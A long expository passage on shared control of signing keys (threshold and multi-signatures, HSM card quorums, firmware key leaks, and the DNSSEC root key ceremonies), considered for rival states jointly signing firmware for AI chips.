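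Holders must handle their nonces as carefully as their shares, because two partial signatures made with the same nonce reveal the share. If holder 1 used the nonce 4 again with the challenge 6, its partial signature would be 4 + 6 × 7 × 10 = 424, which is 6 mod 11. Subtracting the earlier value 2 cancels the nonce and leaves 4 = 7 × (share) mod 11, whose only solution is 10. Shoup observed that threshold schemes of this family seem to require communication between the signers, because they have to create a random value together, whereas RSA signers can work separately.

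Even with fresh nonces, the simple exchange in step 1 is unsafe when several signing sessions run in parallel. A dishonest holder can open many sessions, wait for the honest holder's announcement in each, and only then choose its own announcements. Each choice changes that session's challenge, so with enough sessions the dishonest holder can make the challenges add up to the challenge for a file the honest holder never saw. The sum of the honest holder's partial signatures is then its part of a signature on that file.

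Joux, Loss and Santato (2025) used this kind of attack to break blind Schnorr signatures, a related scheme, in a few seconds with 192 parallel sessions at a realistic key size. One defence is to make every holder publish a hash of its announcement before anyone reveals theirs, which adds a third round of messages. Lindell accepts the extra round in *Simple Three-Round Multiparty Schnorr Signing with Full Simulatability* and criticises efforts to avoid it, since some of the faster schemes are insecure in parallel use. FROST, a later standard, is secure with two rounds. States that sign a few firmware releases a year could instead forbid parallel sessions, but that would be a heavier restriction for a factory that certifies thousands of chips a day.

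### Creating a key without a dealer

In the schemes described so far, a dealer chooses the key and hands out the shares, so the dealer knows the key and every share. No rival state would accept another in that role. In Pedersen's *A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party* (1991), each holder acts as the dealer for a small part of the key.

Three holders could have generated the key 7 together. Holder 1 secretly picks the line 2 + *z*, holder 2 picks 4 + 5*z*, and holder 3 picks 1 + 8*z*. The lines add up to 7 + 14*z*, which is 7 + 3*z* mod 11, but nobody knows this sum. Each holder raises 2 to its constant term, which gives 4, 16 and 2. The holders commit to these values before revealing them, so that none can choose in response to the others. The product of the values is 128, which gives the public key 13 mod 23.

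Each holder then privately sends every other holder one point on its line. Holder 1 computes 3 from its own line and receives 9 from each of the others. Its share is the remainder when the sum, 21, is divided by 11, which is 10. Holders 2 and 3 compute their shares, 2 and 5, in the same way.

A holder could sabotage this by sending a point that isn't on its line. To prevent that, every holder publishes 2 raised to each coefficient of its line, using Paul Feldman's technique. Holder 2 publishes 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 and 2<sup>5</sup> = 32, which leaves 9 when divided by 23. Holder 1 received the point 9 from holder 2 and can now test it. 2<sup>9</sup> leaves 6, and the product of the two published values, 16 × 9 = 144, also leaves 6, so the point is good. In Pedersen's protocol the sender also signs each point. If a test fails, the recipient publishes the point with its signature, and everyone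 can see who cheated.

Pedersen assumed that *n* is at least 2*k* − 1, so that an honest majority remains even if *k* − 1 holders cheat. 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 rules just meet this condition, but a 4-of-5 rule does not. He treated the case where all *n* holders must take part as trivial, since each can keep its own number.

Generating a key without a dealer was harder for RSA, because the holders need a modulus *N* whose prime factors none of them knows. In 2001, Damgård and Koprowski's *Practical Threshold RSA Signatures Without a Trusted Dealer* presented a scheme as efficient as Shoup's that needed neither a dealer nor the special primes his required. Its resistance to sabotage, though not to forgery, depends on a new mathematical assumption.

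Each state now has to trust only the machine that holds its own share. Simmons had achieved this by putting channels in series, but his method required every party to take part.

### Renewing and recovering shares

A firmware signing key may have to last as long as the chips that check it, which could give an intelligence service ten years to steal shares one at a time. In 1995 Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive Secret Sharing*, proposed replacing all the shares at regular intervals without changing the key. If a secret has to last five years and the holders renew their shares weekly, a thief has one week instead of five years to collect enough of them.

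Holders renew their shares by adding a line through zero, which changes every share but not the secret. If they add 4*z* to the line in the example, the shares 10, 2 and 5 become 3, 10 and 6. The new shares of holders 1 and 3 still give the key, since 7 × 3 + 5 × 6 = 51, which leaves 7 when divided by 11. A thief who stole holder 1's old share and holder 3's new one would get 7 × 10 + 5 × 6 = 100, which leaves 1, the wrong key. Each holder contributes a random line through zero, secretly gives every holder a point on it, and adds the points it receives to its old share, so no single holder picks the added line. The public key stays the same, so the chips need no change.

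The holders must also erase their old shares, and no state can prove to another that it has done so. But an old set of shares is useless if fewer than *k* of them survive, so it is enough for *n* − *k* + 1 holders to erase theirs. Herzberg and colleagues also assumed that an intruder controls fewer than half the holders in any one period. Someone who breaks in during a renewal counts as an intruder in both the period before and the period after.

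Holders can also replace a lost share if at least *k* good ones remain. Suppose holder 2 loses its share. Holder 2 could compute the key if it received the shares of holders 1 and 3, so those two first jointly create a random line that passes through zero at position 2, such as *z* − 2. Each adds the line's value at its own position to its share and sends holder 2 the sum. Holder 2 receives 10 − 1 = 9 and 5 + 1 = 6. The line through these two points passes through 2 at position 2, which is the lost share, but its value at position 0 is unrelated to the key.

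### How many can sign, block or disappear

A *k*-of-*n* rule sets how many share holders are needed to sign (*k*) and how many are needed to block a signature (*n* − *k* + 1). It also lets the group sign after losing up to *n* − *k* shares, and prevents a thief with up to *k* − 1 shares from signing.

| Rule | Holders needed to sign | Holders needed to block | Shares the group can lose | Shares a thief can hold without being able to sign |
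|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Losing a share is worse than refusing to use it, because a state that refuses can change its mind. Under a 2-of-2 rule, one fire or forgotten password would permanently prevent the chips from being updated, even if both governments wanted an update. If the chips also needed regular updates to keep working, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, they would all stop. A 5-of-5 rule protects best against theft, but losing any one of the five shares would have the same effect. For states that fear both forgery and obstruction, 3-of-5 looks far more practical, provided they recover each lost share promptly.

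Shoup used separate numbers for the corrupt holders, *t*, and the holders needed to sign, *k*, where others had used a single number for both. A signature proves that at least *k* − *t* honest holders approved it. If two of five holders are corrupt, a 3-of-5 signature proves only that at least one honest holder approved it.

Honest holders may not be independent checks either. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how the US Air Force lost track of six hydrogen bombs for 36 hours in 2007, after crews mistakenly loaded live warheads onto a plane. Storage handlers, ground crew, a driver and the navigator were all supposed to notice, but some skipped their check, and the control centre didn't look up the identification numbers it received. If five people each miss an error one time in ten, all five would miss it only once in 100,000 times if their checks were independent, but that calculation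 fails when each relies on the others.

### One joint signature or a list of separate ones

A simpler way to require several approvals is to have each state sign the firmware with its own key and have the chip count the valid signatures. This multi-signature list needs no shares, dealer or joint protocol. Each state creates its key at home, on its own equipment, and could even use its own signature method if the chip supported it. The list also avoids the parallel-session attack, since the signers never combine their nonces.

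A list requires more of the chip, however. For a threshold signature, the chip stores one public key and makes one check, as chips do now. For a list, it needs all *n* public keys, up to *k* checks, and unchangeable start-up code that counts distinct signers correctly. Desmedt and Frankel cited the larger key directory and the extra data and computation as reasons to prefer threshold signatures. These demands matter less for firmware than for a busy network, because a chip starts up rarely and can store a single hash of the key list and receive the keys with the firmware. The extra code in the root of trust is a more serious problem, since nobody can repair a mistake there.

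A list of signatures shows outsiders exactly who signed. A threshold signature hides this, because any *k* points on the curve give the same secret and leave no trace of which points were used. Boneh and Komlo call the first kind accountable and the second private. Privacy might appeal to a government that wants to approve an update without publicity at home. But under a 3-of-5 rule, three states could sign a malicious update and all five could deny having signed it.

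Micali, Ohta and Reyzin (2001), in *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures*, warned that such anonymity can encourage cheating. They also showed that attaching the signers' names to a threshold signature does not help, because in a 3-of-6 scheme holders *a*, *b* and *c* could sign and list *d*, *e* and *f* as the signers. Keeping the partial signatures as evidence does not prove who signed either. Any *k* holders who pool their shares can compute everyone else's, as holders 1 and 3 could compute holder 2's from the line, and can then forge the others' partial signatures.

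Their alternative compresses a list of signatures into one as short as a single Schnorr signature. The verifier can still identify every signer, and still needs all the public keys. Each participant signs the names of its co-signers along with the message, so that a clerk collecting signatures cannot protect a friend by leaving out the friend's signature when enough others have signed. Micali and colleagues also had to guard against a participant who announces its public key last and chooses it to gain control of the combined key.

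Because the verifier receives the signers' names, it can apply almost any rule, such as approval by the chief executive or by three senior vice-presidents. That would suit Petrie and Aarne's idea of different approvers for different kinds of update. With threshold signatures, the states would normally need a separate shared key for each rule.

Replacing a signer is easier under a threshold scheme, at least in principle. The remaining holders renew their shares, give one to the new member and leave out the departing state. The chips need no change because the public key stays the same. But the departing state keeps its old share, which can still be used to sign if *k* − 1 others have kept theirs from the same period. Pedersen thought that a member's departure would usually require a new key.

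With a list of keys, the chip can stop counting the departed state's key, and nothing that state has kept will help it sign. Every chip must receive the change, though, and if the keys or their hash are stored in fuses, the designers must have provided spare slots or a way for the current signers to authorise a new list. A chip that has been switched off in a warehouse would still accept the departed state's signature when next turned on.

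## Hardware modules and quorums of card holders, from the 1990s

Banks and certificate authorities usually share control of a key more simply than with threshold signatures. They keep the whole key inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine that signs files without releasing the key, and divide up the means of unlocking it. Since the 1990s, they have often used a set of smart cards, any *k* of which are enough to unlock the key.

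For cash machines, banks split a key into two numbers that add up to it and give one to each of two people. *Nuclear Command and Control* points out that if each person held half the digits instead, the key would have to be twice as long to be equally safe, because a corrupt employee would have only the other half to guess. The banks' method requires both people to be available, whereas a *k*-of-*n* card set needs only *k* of its *n* holders.

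### From blank cards to a signature

Entrust's *nShield Security World v13.9.6 Management Guide* (2026) describes a current system of this kind. The owner starts with an HSM and blank cards. The HSM erases itself, generates a new master key and makes an encrypted backup of it. It then splits the keys to that backup among a set of administrator cards. In one of the guide's examples, any three of five cards are enough to decrypt the backup.

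For everyday work, the owner issues a separate set of operator cards. The HSM generates the signing key and encrypts it, and an ordinary computer stores the encrypted file. Each operator card holds a fragment of the key that decrypts this file, so someone who copies only the computer's disk cannot recover the signing key. Each card can also have its own passphrase.

To sign, the required number of operators insert their cards and enter any passphrases. The HSM rebuilds the protecting key from the fragments, decrypts the signing key in its own memory and signs what the connected computer sends. With a standard card set, the signing key disappears from memory as soon as someone removes the last card. With a "persistent" set, the key can stay there after the operators have left with their cards, until a time limit expires or the program that loaded it disconnects.

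While the key is loaded, the operators have no direct control over what that program submits. Entrust warns that its system can check whether a user may use a key, but not whether the message is accurate. One high-security mode lets the owner limit how many times certain keys can be used after each authorisation. With a limit of one, the card holders would have to authorise every signature separately, which would be unworkable for a bank but quite practical for states that sign a few firmware releases a year.

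The administrator cards are for emergencies. If the HSM breaks, the owner can use them with the backup to load the master key into a new one. The owner can also use them to authorise a replacement for a lost set of operator cards, so they provide a second way to reach the signing key. Entrust acknowledges that an attacker with the administrator cards and a copy of the recovery data could recreate the whole system. Dividing the operator cards among five states could therefore be useless if one of them kept the administrator cards.

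The owner can disable recovery of signing keys only when setting up the system. If recovery is disabled, losing too many operator cards makes the key permanently unusable. Even after the owner replaces the administrator cards, the old set still works with old backups, so Entrust recommends erasing it as soon as the new set exists.

Entrust advises setting *k* below *n*, so that one faulty card cannot lock everyone out, but above half of *n*. While one group holds *k* cards, no other group can then unlock the key. Thales' *Create a new Security Domain* gives an example with a lower threshold, in which any three of eight security officers can rebuild the authority that controls a group of HSMs. This is convenient when some officers are away, but if two rival blocs held four cards each, either could act without the other.

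### Trusting the machine and its keeper

An HSM brings the complete key together every time it signs, as Shamir's cheque-signing device does and a threshold signature scheme does not. The card holders share only the permission to use the key.

The card holders therefore have to trust the HSM's maker not to keep the key loaded after the cards are removed, or to sign a second file along with the one they approved. HSMs also receive firmware updates. States that moved a chip vendor's signing key into an HSM would still have to trust a vendor, in this case the HSM's maker.

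They also have to trust whoever has physical possession of the HSM, who can spend years trying to open it or can unplug it. The same party probably also runs the connected computer, and Entrust relies on that computer's operating system to control who can reach the system's data. Entrust tells card holders never to use a card reader they do not trust, but an official visiting a rival's data centre would find that hard to follow.

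An HSM can also keep a tamper-evident log. Entrust recommends logging every use of important keys that are rarely used for signing, such as a certificate authority's root key. Anyone with the right public key can verify the log. The log would expose an operator who signed something in secret, but a dishonest manufacturer could build an HSM that left entries out.

Hardware security modules (HSMs) would be more useful to rival states if each state kept one share of a threshold key in its own HSM, controlled by cards its own officials held. A dishonest manufacturer would then get only one share, unless several states had bought from it.

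### Witnesses at certificate authorities

A public certificate authority is a company that certifies the keys of websites. Browsers accept its root key without further proof, so someone who secretly copied that key could impersonate any site. The Baseline Requirements of the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, set rules for creating root keys.

The authority must write and follow a script for the session. Staff in designated trusted roles generate the key inside an HSM in a physically secured place, and no one person may control the process. A qualified auditor must watch, or the authority must film the whole session. The auditor then reports on whether the authority followed its procedure and protected the key. Backing up or recovering the key later takes at least two people.

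An auditor can see whether someone departed from the script or left the room with a backup. The HSM generates the key out of the auditor's sight, so the auditor relies on earlier laboratory tests of that model. If the HSM generated keys that its maker could predict, the session would still look normal.

The rules are enforceable because browser makers can stop accepting an authority's certificates, which would ruin most authorities. A government that broke the rules of a shared key ceremony would face no comparable penalty unless a treaty provided one.

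### Signing keys that escaped from firmware makers

Computer makers have often been much less careful with firmware keys. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes private keys that companies stored unencrypted or behind easily guessed passwords, and urges the industry to use hardware security modules.

The 2023 theft from the computer maker MSI gives an idea of the damage when signing keys are stolen. The thieves demanded $4 million and began publishing the data when, by their account, MSI refused to pay, according to Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) found that the stolen firmware signing keys covered 57 products. It gives a count of 166 products for the keys to Boot Guard, Intel's start-up check, while Help Net Security,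 reporting Binarly's analysis when the leak began, gives 116.

The damage also spread beyond MSI. One leaked Intel key, which can unlock debugging functions, turned up on devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller makers. Computers with Boot Guard store a hash of the maker's public key in fuses that nobody can change afterwards. As Matrosov and Pagani note, a leak from years ago therefore still endangers those machines.

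Some keys have leaked without being stolen. The CERT Coordination Center (2025), an American clearing house for security flaws, reported that the laptop maker Clevo had included private Boot Guard keys in its own firmware update packages.

Test keys caused a larger failure, which Binarly disclosed in 2024 and named PKfail. On most PCs, a platform key controls which other keys the computer will trust when it starts. CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that the computer maker is expected to create this key in an HSM. Firmware suppliers provide temporary keys for testing, with names such as "DO NOT TRUST". Many makers forgot to replace them, and no automatic check stopped the computers from shipping with them.

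Matrosov and Pagani found non-production keys in about 10% of 80,000 firmware images from roughly the previous decade. The private half of one of these keys was public on the code-sharing site GitHub for about six months in 2023. Candid.Technology's *pkfail flaw affects 972 devices 791 firmware* put the number of models affected by the flaw at 972 in September 2024, up from an initial 513. By then, users had uploaded 10,095 images to Binarly's free checking service, and 791 contained an untrusted key. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) lists medical devices, cash machines and voting machines among the affected products.

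American Megatrends, which supplied most of the keys, responded that it provides them for development, not production. Its competitor Phoenix Technologies said every firmware supplier had at some point had a customer who failed to replace such keys. Publicity seems to have helped, since Matrosov and Pagani found almost no affected new firmware in 2025.

These computers accepted a key other than the real one, so even a perfect quorum over the real key would not have protected them. States that share a firmware signing key would also need to examine finished chips to confirm that they accept no test or debugging keys.

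### A lost key and six live warheads

Quorums can also fail without an attack. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for academic cryptographers, elects its leaders online with a system called Helios. In 2025 it encrypted the votes so that all three trustees had to act together to decrypt the result. After voting closed on 16 November, two trustees supplied their parts, but the third had irretrievably lost his private key, so nobody could read the result.

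Schneier (2025) reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the trustee was Moti Yung. Yung is a cryptographer who co-wrote *Proactive Secret Sharing*, the 1995 paper on renewing shares. Share recovery could not have helped here, because it needs *k* surviving shares and, under the 3-of-3 rule, losing one share left too few.

Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* reports that the association voided the election and started a new one on 21 November with the same candidates. Yung resigned as trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him. The association also adopted a 2-of-3 rule and promised clearer written procedures for trustees. The new rule allows any two trustees to secretly decrypt individual votes, which the old rule was designed to prevent.

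The IACR lost about a month, but states could not simply replace a firmware key whose public half is already burned into the fuses of their chips.

When the US Air Force flew six live warheads by mistake in 2007, everyone needed for the checks was present, but people skipped them. *Nuclear Command and Control* traces this to habit, because the airmen had replaced the official procedure with their own informal checklist. The handlers' schedule was out of date. The ground crew did not look through the small glass windows that would have shown whether the warheads were real, and the navigator did not look at the wing carrying the live missiles. After landing, the plane stood unguarded for nine hours before anyone noticed the live warheads.

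Holders of signing cards could slip into the same habit, and a 5-of-5 signature would then prove only that five people had turned up.

The same chapter describes one holder who did think for himself. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, and its captain believed that war had begun. He wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, which required the agreement of three senior officers, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Refusal was also the safe choice in that situation, but a state that refuses to sign firmware may leave a dangerous security hole open. Its card holder therefore needs enough technical help to tell a bad update from an urgent one.

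### Card holders without a common employer

Rival states could adopt many of these practices unchanged. A written script, a camera, a witness from each side and a fresh authorisation for every signature do not require the states to trust each other. Rivals may check more carefully than the airmen did, since each has reason to suspect the others. That advantage would shrink if smaller states without chip experts followed an ally's advice, because five signatures might then rest on only two examinations.

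Discipline among card holders is harder to transfer to rival states. A bank can order an employee to bring a card to work, take the card back when the employee leaves, and dismiss someone who skips a check. The IACR could replace its trustee within days because he resigned and everyone accepted the association's authority to appoint another. Even the key on GitHub was removed through a legal process, a notice under American copyright law. But a government will not dismiss an official for withholding a card on its orders, and no foreign court can compel that government to return the card.

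A treaty would therefore have to settle in advance how long a holder may be absent, who may approve a replacement and how many administrator cards a replacement requires. It would also have to choose a country to host the HSM, and that country's police could seize it. A second HSM in another country would allow signing to continue after a seizure, but it would also put a machine able to hold the whole key within another government's reach.

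## The DNS root key, 2007 to 2026

Since 2010, card holders with no common employer have helped guard the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), one of the internet's most important keys. DNS turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses computers use. It is organised as a tree, with the root zone at the top. This small file lists every top-level domain, such as .com, .fr or .cn, and the servers that answer for it. A program called a resolver, usually run by an internet provider, starts from this file and works down to the address a customer wants.

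The DNS originally gave no proof that an answer was genuine, so engineers added signatures in a set of extensions called DNSSEC. The root zone contains a hash of each top-level domain's key, which creates a chain of trust. Anyone who trusts the root can check .fr, and then the names under .fr (IANA, *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator*, 2020). IANA, which manages the root zone, is run by Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of ICANN, the Californian non-profit corporation that coordinates internet names.

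The root has two key pairs. Verisign, an American company, holds the zone signing key and signs the root zone file with it. PTI holds the key signing key, which is what people usually mean by "the root key". It signs only a short list of public keys, including Verisign's current one. Resolvers worldwide store the public half of the key signing key and accept it without further proof.

Someone with the private root key could certify their own zone key, sign a false root file with a different entry for .fr, and send it to any resolver whose traffic they could intercept. That resolver would then accept forged addresses for French banks and ministries. In April 2007, the engineer David Conrad confirmed on a network operators' mailing list that only the key's holder could forge DNSSEC answers. A contributor who signed as bill (2007) quoted the exchange.

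Engineers disagreed about how much power the root key gave its holder. Hoffman (2007), in *DNSSEC to be strangled at birth*, argued that the key controls only the contents of the root. To interfere further down the tree, the holder would have to take a whole domain away from its operator or sign names that belong under someone else's key, and either would be obvious. This is a good argument that large-scale abuse would be noticed, but it is weaker for a forgery sent to a single resolver, which nobody else might ever see.

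### Proposals to divide the root key

In 2007 the US government had to approve every change to the root zone. The Internet Governance Project's *Securing the Root* (2007) describes the procedure. A domain's operator sent a request to ICANN, which checked it and passed it to the Department of Commerce. After the department authorised the change, Verisign edited and distributed the root zone file. Most top-level domains belonged to countries, and control of them was already a sensitive question.

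In spring 2007, news of a US Department of Homeland Security report on DNSSEC led some engineers to suspect that the department wanted to control the root key itself. Kuerbis (2007), in *IGP Paper Released on DNSSEC and Securing the Root*, cited the international reaction as evidence that control of the key should be decentralised. The Internet Governance Project (IGP), a group of internet policy researchers, presented its plan in Washington on 17 May.

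In *Securing The Root* (2007), Kuerbis and Mueller sought to weaken the American monopoly without sharing power among governments, which they thought had its own risks. They proposed several non-governmental "root key operators", each with its own root key and zone key. Every operator would sign the common list of keys and then a copy of the root file, and Verisign would merge the copies. A resolver could rely on any one operator's key, or on several if its owner wanted more assurance.

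For a resolver that relied on one key, this was a multi-signature list with *k* equal to 1. No operator could block the others, and the system would survive the loss of any one of them. But each operator could forge the root for every resolver that trusted its key. To guard against this, the Project proposed that Verisign and the operators compare the signed files before publication. This would catch a false file submitted for publication, but not one that an operator signed privately and sent directly to a victim.

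One reader of the proposal raised a different objection, that the operators would have little choice but to sign blindly whatever Verisign gave them, so the political gain was not obvious. Thierry Moreau, another reader, replied that an operator who disagreed could sign an edited file, and that Verisign should publish the result without trying to settle the dispute. The signatures would then show a dispute over a country's domain, but each resolver's owner would have to decide which side to believe.

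Verisign proposed a more conventional split in September 2008. According to the Internet Governance Project's summary, Verisign would keep the zone key and several organisations would share the root key under an *m*-of-*n* rule. The intended holders were the twelve organisations that run the root servers, and any five of them could authorise a new zone key. Nine of the twelve were American, including some US government agencies, so the American operators could have authorised a new zone key without the consent of the other three.

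Neither plan was adopted, most likely because the decision belonged to the Department of Commerce. ICANN (2008) acknowledged that it could take a role in signing the root only with the department's approval. In its *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008), VeriSign kept the existing roles of ICANN, VeriSign and the department, and said that this followed the department's stated position. It also offered to act as custodian of the root key. A plan whose main benefit was to remove the department from the process had little chance of being approved. There was also pressure to act quickly, since newly discovered weaknesses in the DNS had increased demand for a signed root, and reusing existing roles was simpler than creating new institutions.

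When DNSSEC signing of the root began in 2010, ICANN held the root key and Verisign the zone key. Outsiders took part as individuals, called Trusted Community Representatives. The US government gave up its oversight in 2016, but ICANN still holds the root key and Verisign the zone key. Verisign now maintains the root zone under a contract with ICANN.

### One ceremony from start to finish

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists every session at which staff have used the root key, normally four a year. PTI has one secure site in El Segundo, California, and another in Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has its own hardware security modules (HSMs) and seven Crypto Officers, whose smart cards unlock the root key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven to activate a module. The officers must come from separate organisations, and none may be affiliated with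 PTI, ICANN or Verisign.

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) documents the session at El Segundo on 11 February 2026, which began at 10 a.m. and was due to end at 3:30 p.m., with a break for lunch. Its main purpose was to approve Verisign's zone key for the second quarter of the year.

1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness, both from the staff, open the safe room together.
2. Two more members of staff, the safe security controllers, open the safes. One safe contains the HSMs and the other contains the officers' deposit boxes.
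3. Three Crypto Officers open their boxes with metal keys that they have brought from home, and take out the smart cards.
4. The staff start a signing computer from a published operating system image. IANA also publishes the image's hash, so outsiders can check that they have the same version.
5. The staff load Verisign's signing request, which contains the public zone keys for the coming quarter. They confirm that it is genuine either by a proof that leads back to the previous set of keys or through known Verisign representatives.
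6. The officers insert their cards one at a time, and the HSM signs the list of keys. The officers have to stay for as long as it is active.
7. The staff shut the HSM down, and put it and the cards back in numbered, tamper-evident bags in the safes.

The session needs at least seven people filling four roles, and nobody may hold more than one role. Nobody who helps control the root key may also help control Verisign's zone key.

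The smart cards normally stay in the building, so an officer has custody only of a key to a deposit box. The cards' PIN offers no protection because the published policy sets it to 11223344 for every card.

Each signature on the list of keys lasts for at most 21 days, so a ceremony has to produce a series of them to cover three months. If the ceremonies stopped, the last signatures would eventually expire, and resolvers that check DNSSEC would start rejecting answers for the whole internet. Petrie and colleagues propose a similar design for AI chips, which would stop working without regular updates. Five of the seven officers at a site would have to refuse to prevent signing there, so preventing it at both sites would require ten of the fourteen to refuse.

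IANA broadcasts the ceremonies live. For the February session it also published the planned script, a copy annotated with what happened, footage from three audit cameras, and logs from the HSM and the signing computer. The signing logs show that staff prepared extra signatures in case they had to reverse the root key change planned for October. External auditors examine the records every year. According to IANA (2026), the audit for the year to 30 November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row to find no exceptions.

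### Seven holders of the means of recovery

Each site keeps encrypted backups of the root key in case a fire or fault destroys both of its HSMs. A separate group of seven people, the Recovery Key Share Holders, has shares of the key that decrypts the backups. Under the current policy, five of the seven are needed to rebuild the decryption key, and no person or organisation may ever hold all of it.

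Unlike the Crypto Officers, these holders take their shares away with them. Even if all seven conspired, they could not sign anything without help, because the encrypted backups are in the safes and reaching them takes three staff members. Once a year, IANA asks the holders to prove they still have their shares.

The higher threshold makes theft harder but loss more serious. Losing three shares would make recovery from the backups impossible, but the officers at one site could lose four of their seven box keys and still activate an HSM. IANA accepts this because recovery shares are needed only after several other failures. While one HSM works, the staff can also issue a new set of shares. The policy has separate procedures for losing between two and four shares and for losing more than four. In April 2024 IANA replaced two holders and reissued the cards.

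### A postponed rollover, a jammed safe and a pandemic

Replacing the root key, called a rollover, is difficult because every validating resolver (one that checks signatures) has to learn the new public key first. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes an automatic method, in which IANA adds the new key to the root zone, signed with the current one, and resolvers accept it after seeing it there for a set period, usually 30 days. A resolver that is switched off or badly configured can miss the new key. The method also depends on the current key being safe, since anyone who stole it could announce a new key in the same way. Conrad warned in 2007 that in an emergency, people would have to update every validating resolver by hand.

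The staff created the first replacement key on 27 October 2016 and planned to start using it in October 2017, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026). Shortly before the planned start, some resolvers began reporting to the root servers which root keys they trusted, and the reports suggested that a number of them did not have the new one. APNIC Labs, the research arm of the Asia-Pacific internet registry, noted that these reports were only an indirect guide to how many people used each resolver, since one without the new key might serve a million customers or none.

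ICANN postponed the key change for a year because of what a timeline from NOG.FI, the Finnish network operators' group, calls "noisy metrics". The change went ahead on 11 October 2018. Afterwards, ICANN had heard of only two internet providers with outages possibly related to it. APNIC Labs thought this claim should be checked against other data and took its own measurements. The postponement did little harm because the old key was still secure. If the key had been stolen, ICANN would have had to choose between breaking some people's connections and leaving everyone exposed.

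The next failure was a jammed lock, which kept staff at El Segundo from opening one of the safes for Ceremony 40, planned for Wednesday 12 February 2020. The ceremony took place that Sunday, after a locksmith had opened the safe. The signatures already in use were still valid for weeks, so internet users noticed nothing. The incident showed that a locksmith could open a safe within a few days without the usual means.

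The pandemic then kept the officers at home. On 7 April 2020 PTI changed its policy to let the staff make signatures further in advance. At the ceremony on 23 April the staff signed for three quarters instead of one, and they did the same on 11 February 2021. Under the amended rules, PTI keeps the extra signatures in storage and hands them to Verisign only when they are within 180 days of expiring. Making the extra signatures requires the consent of PTI and Verisign and the approval of senior managers at both, but not a vote of the officers.

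According to NOG.FI's timeline, face-to-face ceremonies did not resume until 2022. In the meantime, several officers gave their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff, who opened the boxes and used the cards while the officers watched online. Since the PIN is public, the staff then had everything they needed to use the root key. The remaining safeguards were the cameras and the number of people watching.

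There is no sign that anyone misused the key, and keeping the internet working was surely the right priority. Rival states could hardly make the same exception, because a state that could not send its official would be asked to post its means of approval to another state's territory, and an emergency would be enough for a state to bypass the quorum.

### A supplier withdraws its module

In April 2023 the staff generated another replacement root key, and in July they copied it to the second site. Then the maker of the Keyper, the HSM that had held the root key since 2010, announced that it would end support for the model. The staff abandoned the new key without using it. On 26 April 2024 they generated the current replacement, KSK-2024, on Luna modules from another manufacturer, Thales.

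The change shows how much the arrangement depends on a very small market. The policy had required HSMs certified to level 4, the highest level of the US government's standard. It now also accepts modules certified to level 3 of the standard's newer version, and modules still under review. Few manufacturers offer level 4, so PTI could keep the old requirement only while someone sold a suitable product.

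PTI could choose the replacement HSM itself. States sharing a signing key would have to agree on a replacement, and each might object to a manufacturer from a rival's country. They would also have to supervise each new copy of the key made during the replacement, and the destruction of the old machines. PTI destroyed four old HSMs at its ceremonies of April and August 2026, and it plans to delete the previous root key and decommission related equipment in April 2027.

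### The rollover of 11 October 2026

The root key is supposed to last about five years, but APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) notes that keys have stayed in use longer. The first two keys each served for eight years. IANA published the third, KSK-2024, on its website in July 2024 and added it to the root zone on 11 January 2025. Resolvers that update their trusted keys automatically could trust it from 10 February, which left twenty months before the rollover to find resolvers that did not trust it.

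APNIC's May 2026 article again examined which keys resolvers reported trusting. This method misses resolvers that send no reports, and it is still unclear how many people depend on each resolver. ICANN (2026) told network administrators that they had to take their own steps before the root key changed. In September, Branscombe (2026) reported in *Key change* that most people would never notice the change, except possibly where AI-written code had set up its own DNS configuration.

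Signing with the new key began at 14:00 UTC on 11 October. On 15 October, ICANN announced that the rollover had been completed as planned; JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) summarises the statement in Japanese. ICANN had received reports that some systems were affected and was still assessing them. It will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. The replacement for KSK-2024 is due to be generated on 30 April 2027.

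ICANN is also considering changing the signature algorithm. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) summarises 12 submissions, which ranged from broad support to technical concerns.

This kind of change is easier for resolvers than for AI chips, since most resolvers are permanently online and their owners want them to work. An AI chip might sit offline in a warehouse for those twenty months, or belong to a state that would rather keep an old key because it had more control over it.

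### A quorum inside one country

The root key is the best evidence that people from many countries can jointly supervise a signing key for a long time. Ceremonies have continued for sixteen years through a broken safe, a pandemic and the loss of a supplier. Anyone can watch the recordings and read the script. IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists plans for an emergency rollover, for disasters and for transferring PTI's role to a successor. A treaty would also have to cover such a transfer.

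The root key is much less protected against a government than against dishonest individuals. IANA's practice statement puts the chance of finding enough colluding people at less than one in a million if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. On the same assumption, the chance that at least three of the seven officers at a site are dishonest is about 1 in 270, so most of the estimated protection comes from the four staff members who must also take part. The calculation treats each person's dishonesty as independent, but an order from ICANN's management or an American court would reach all four staff members at once.

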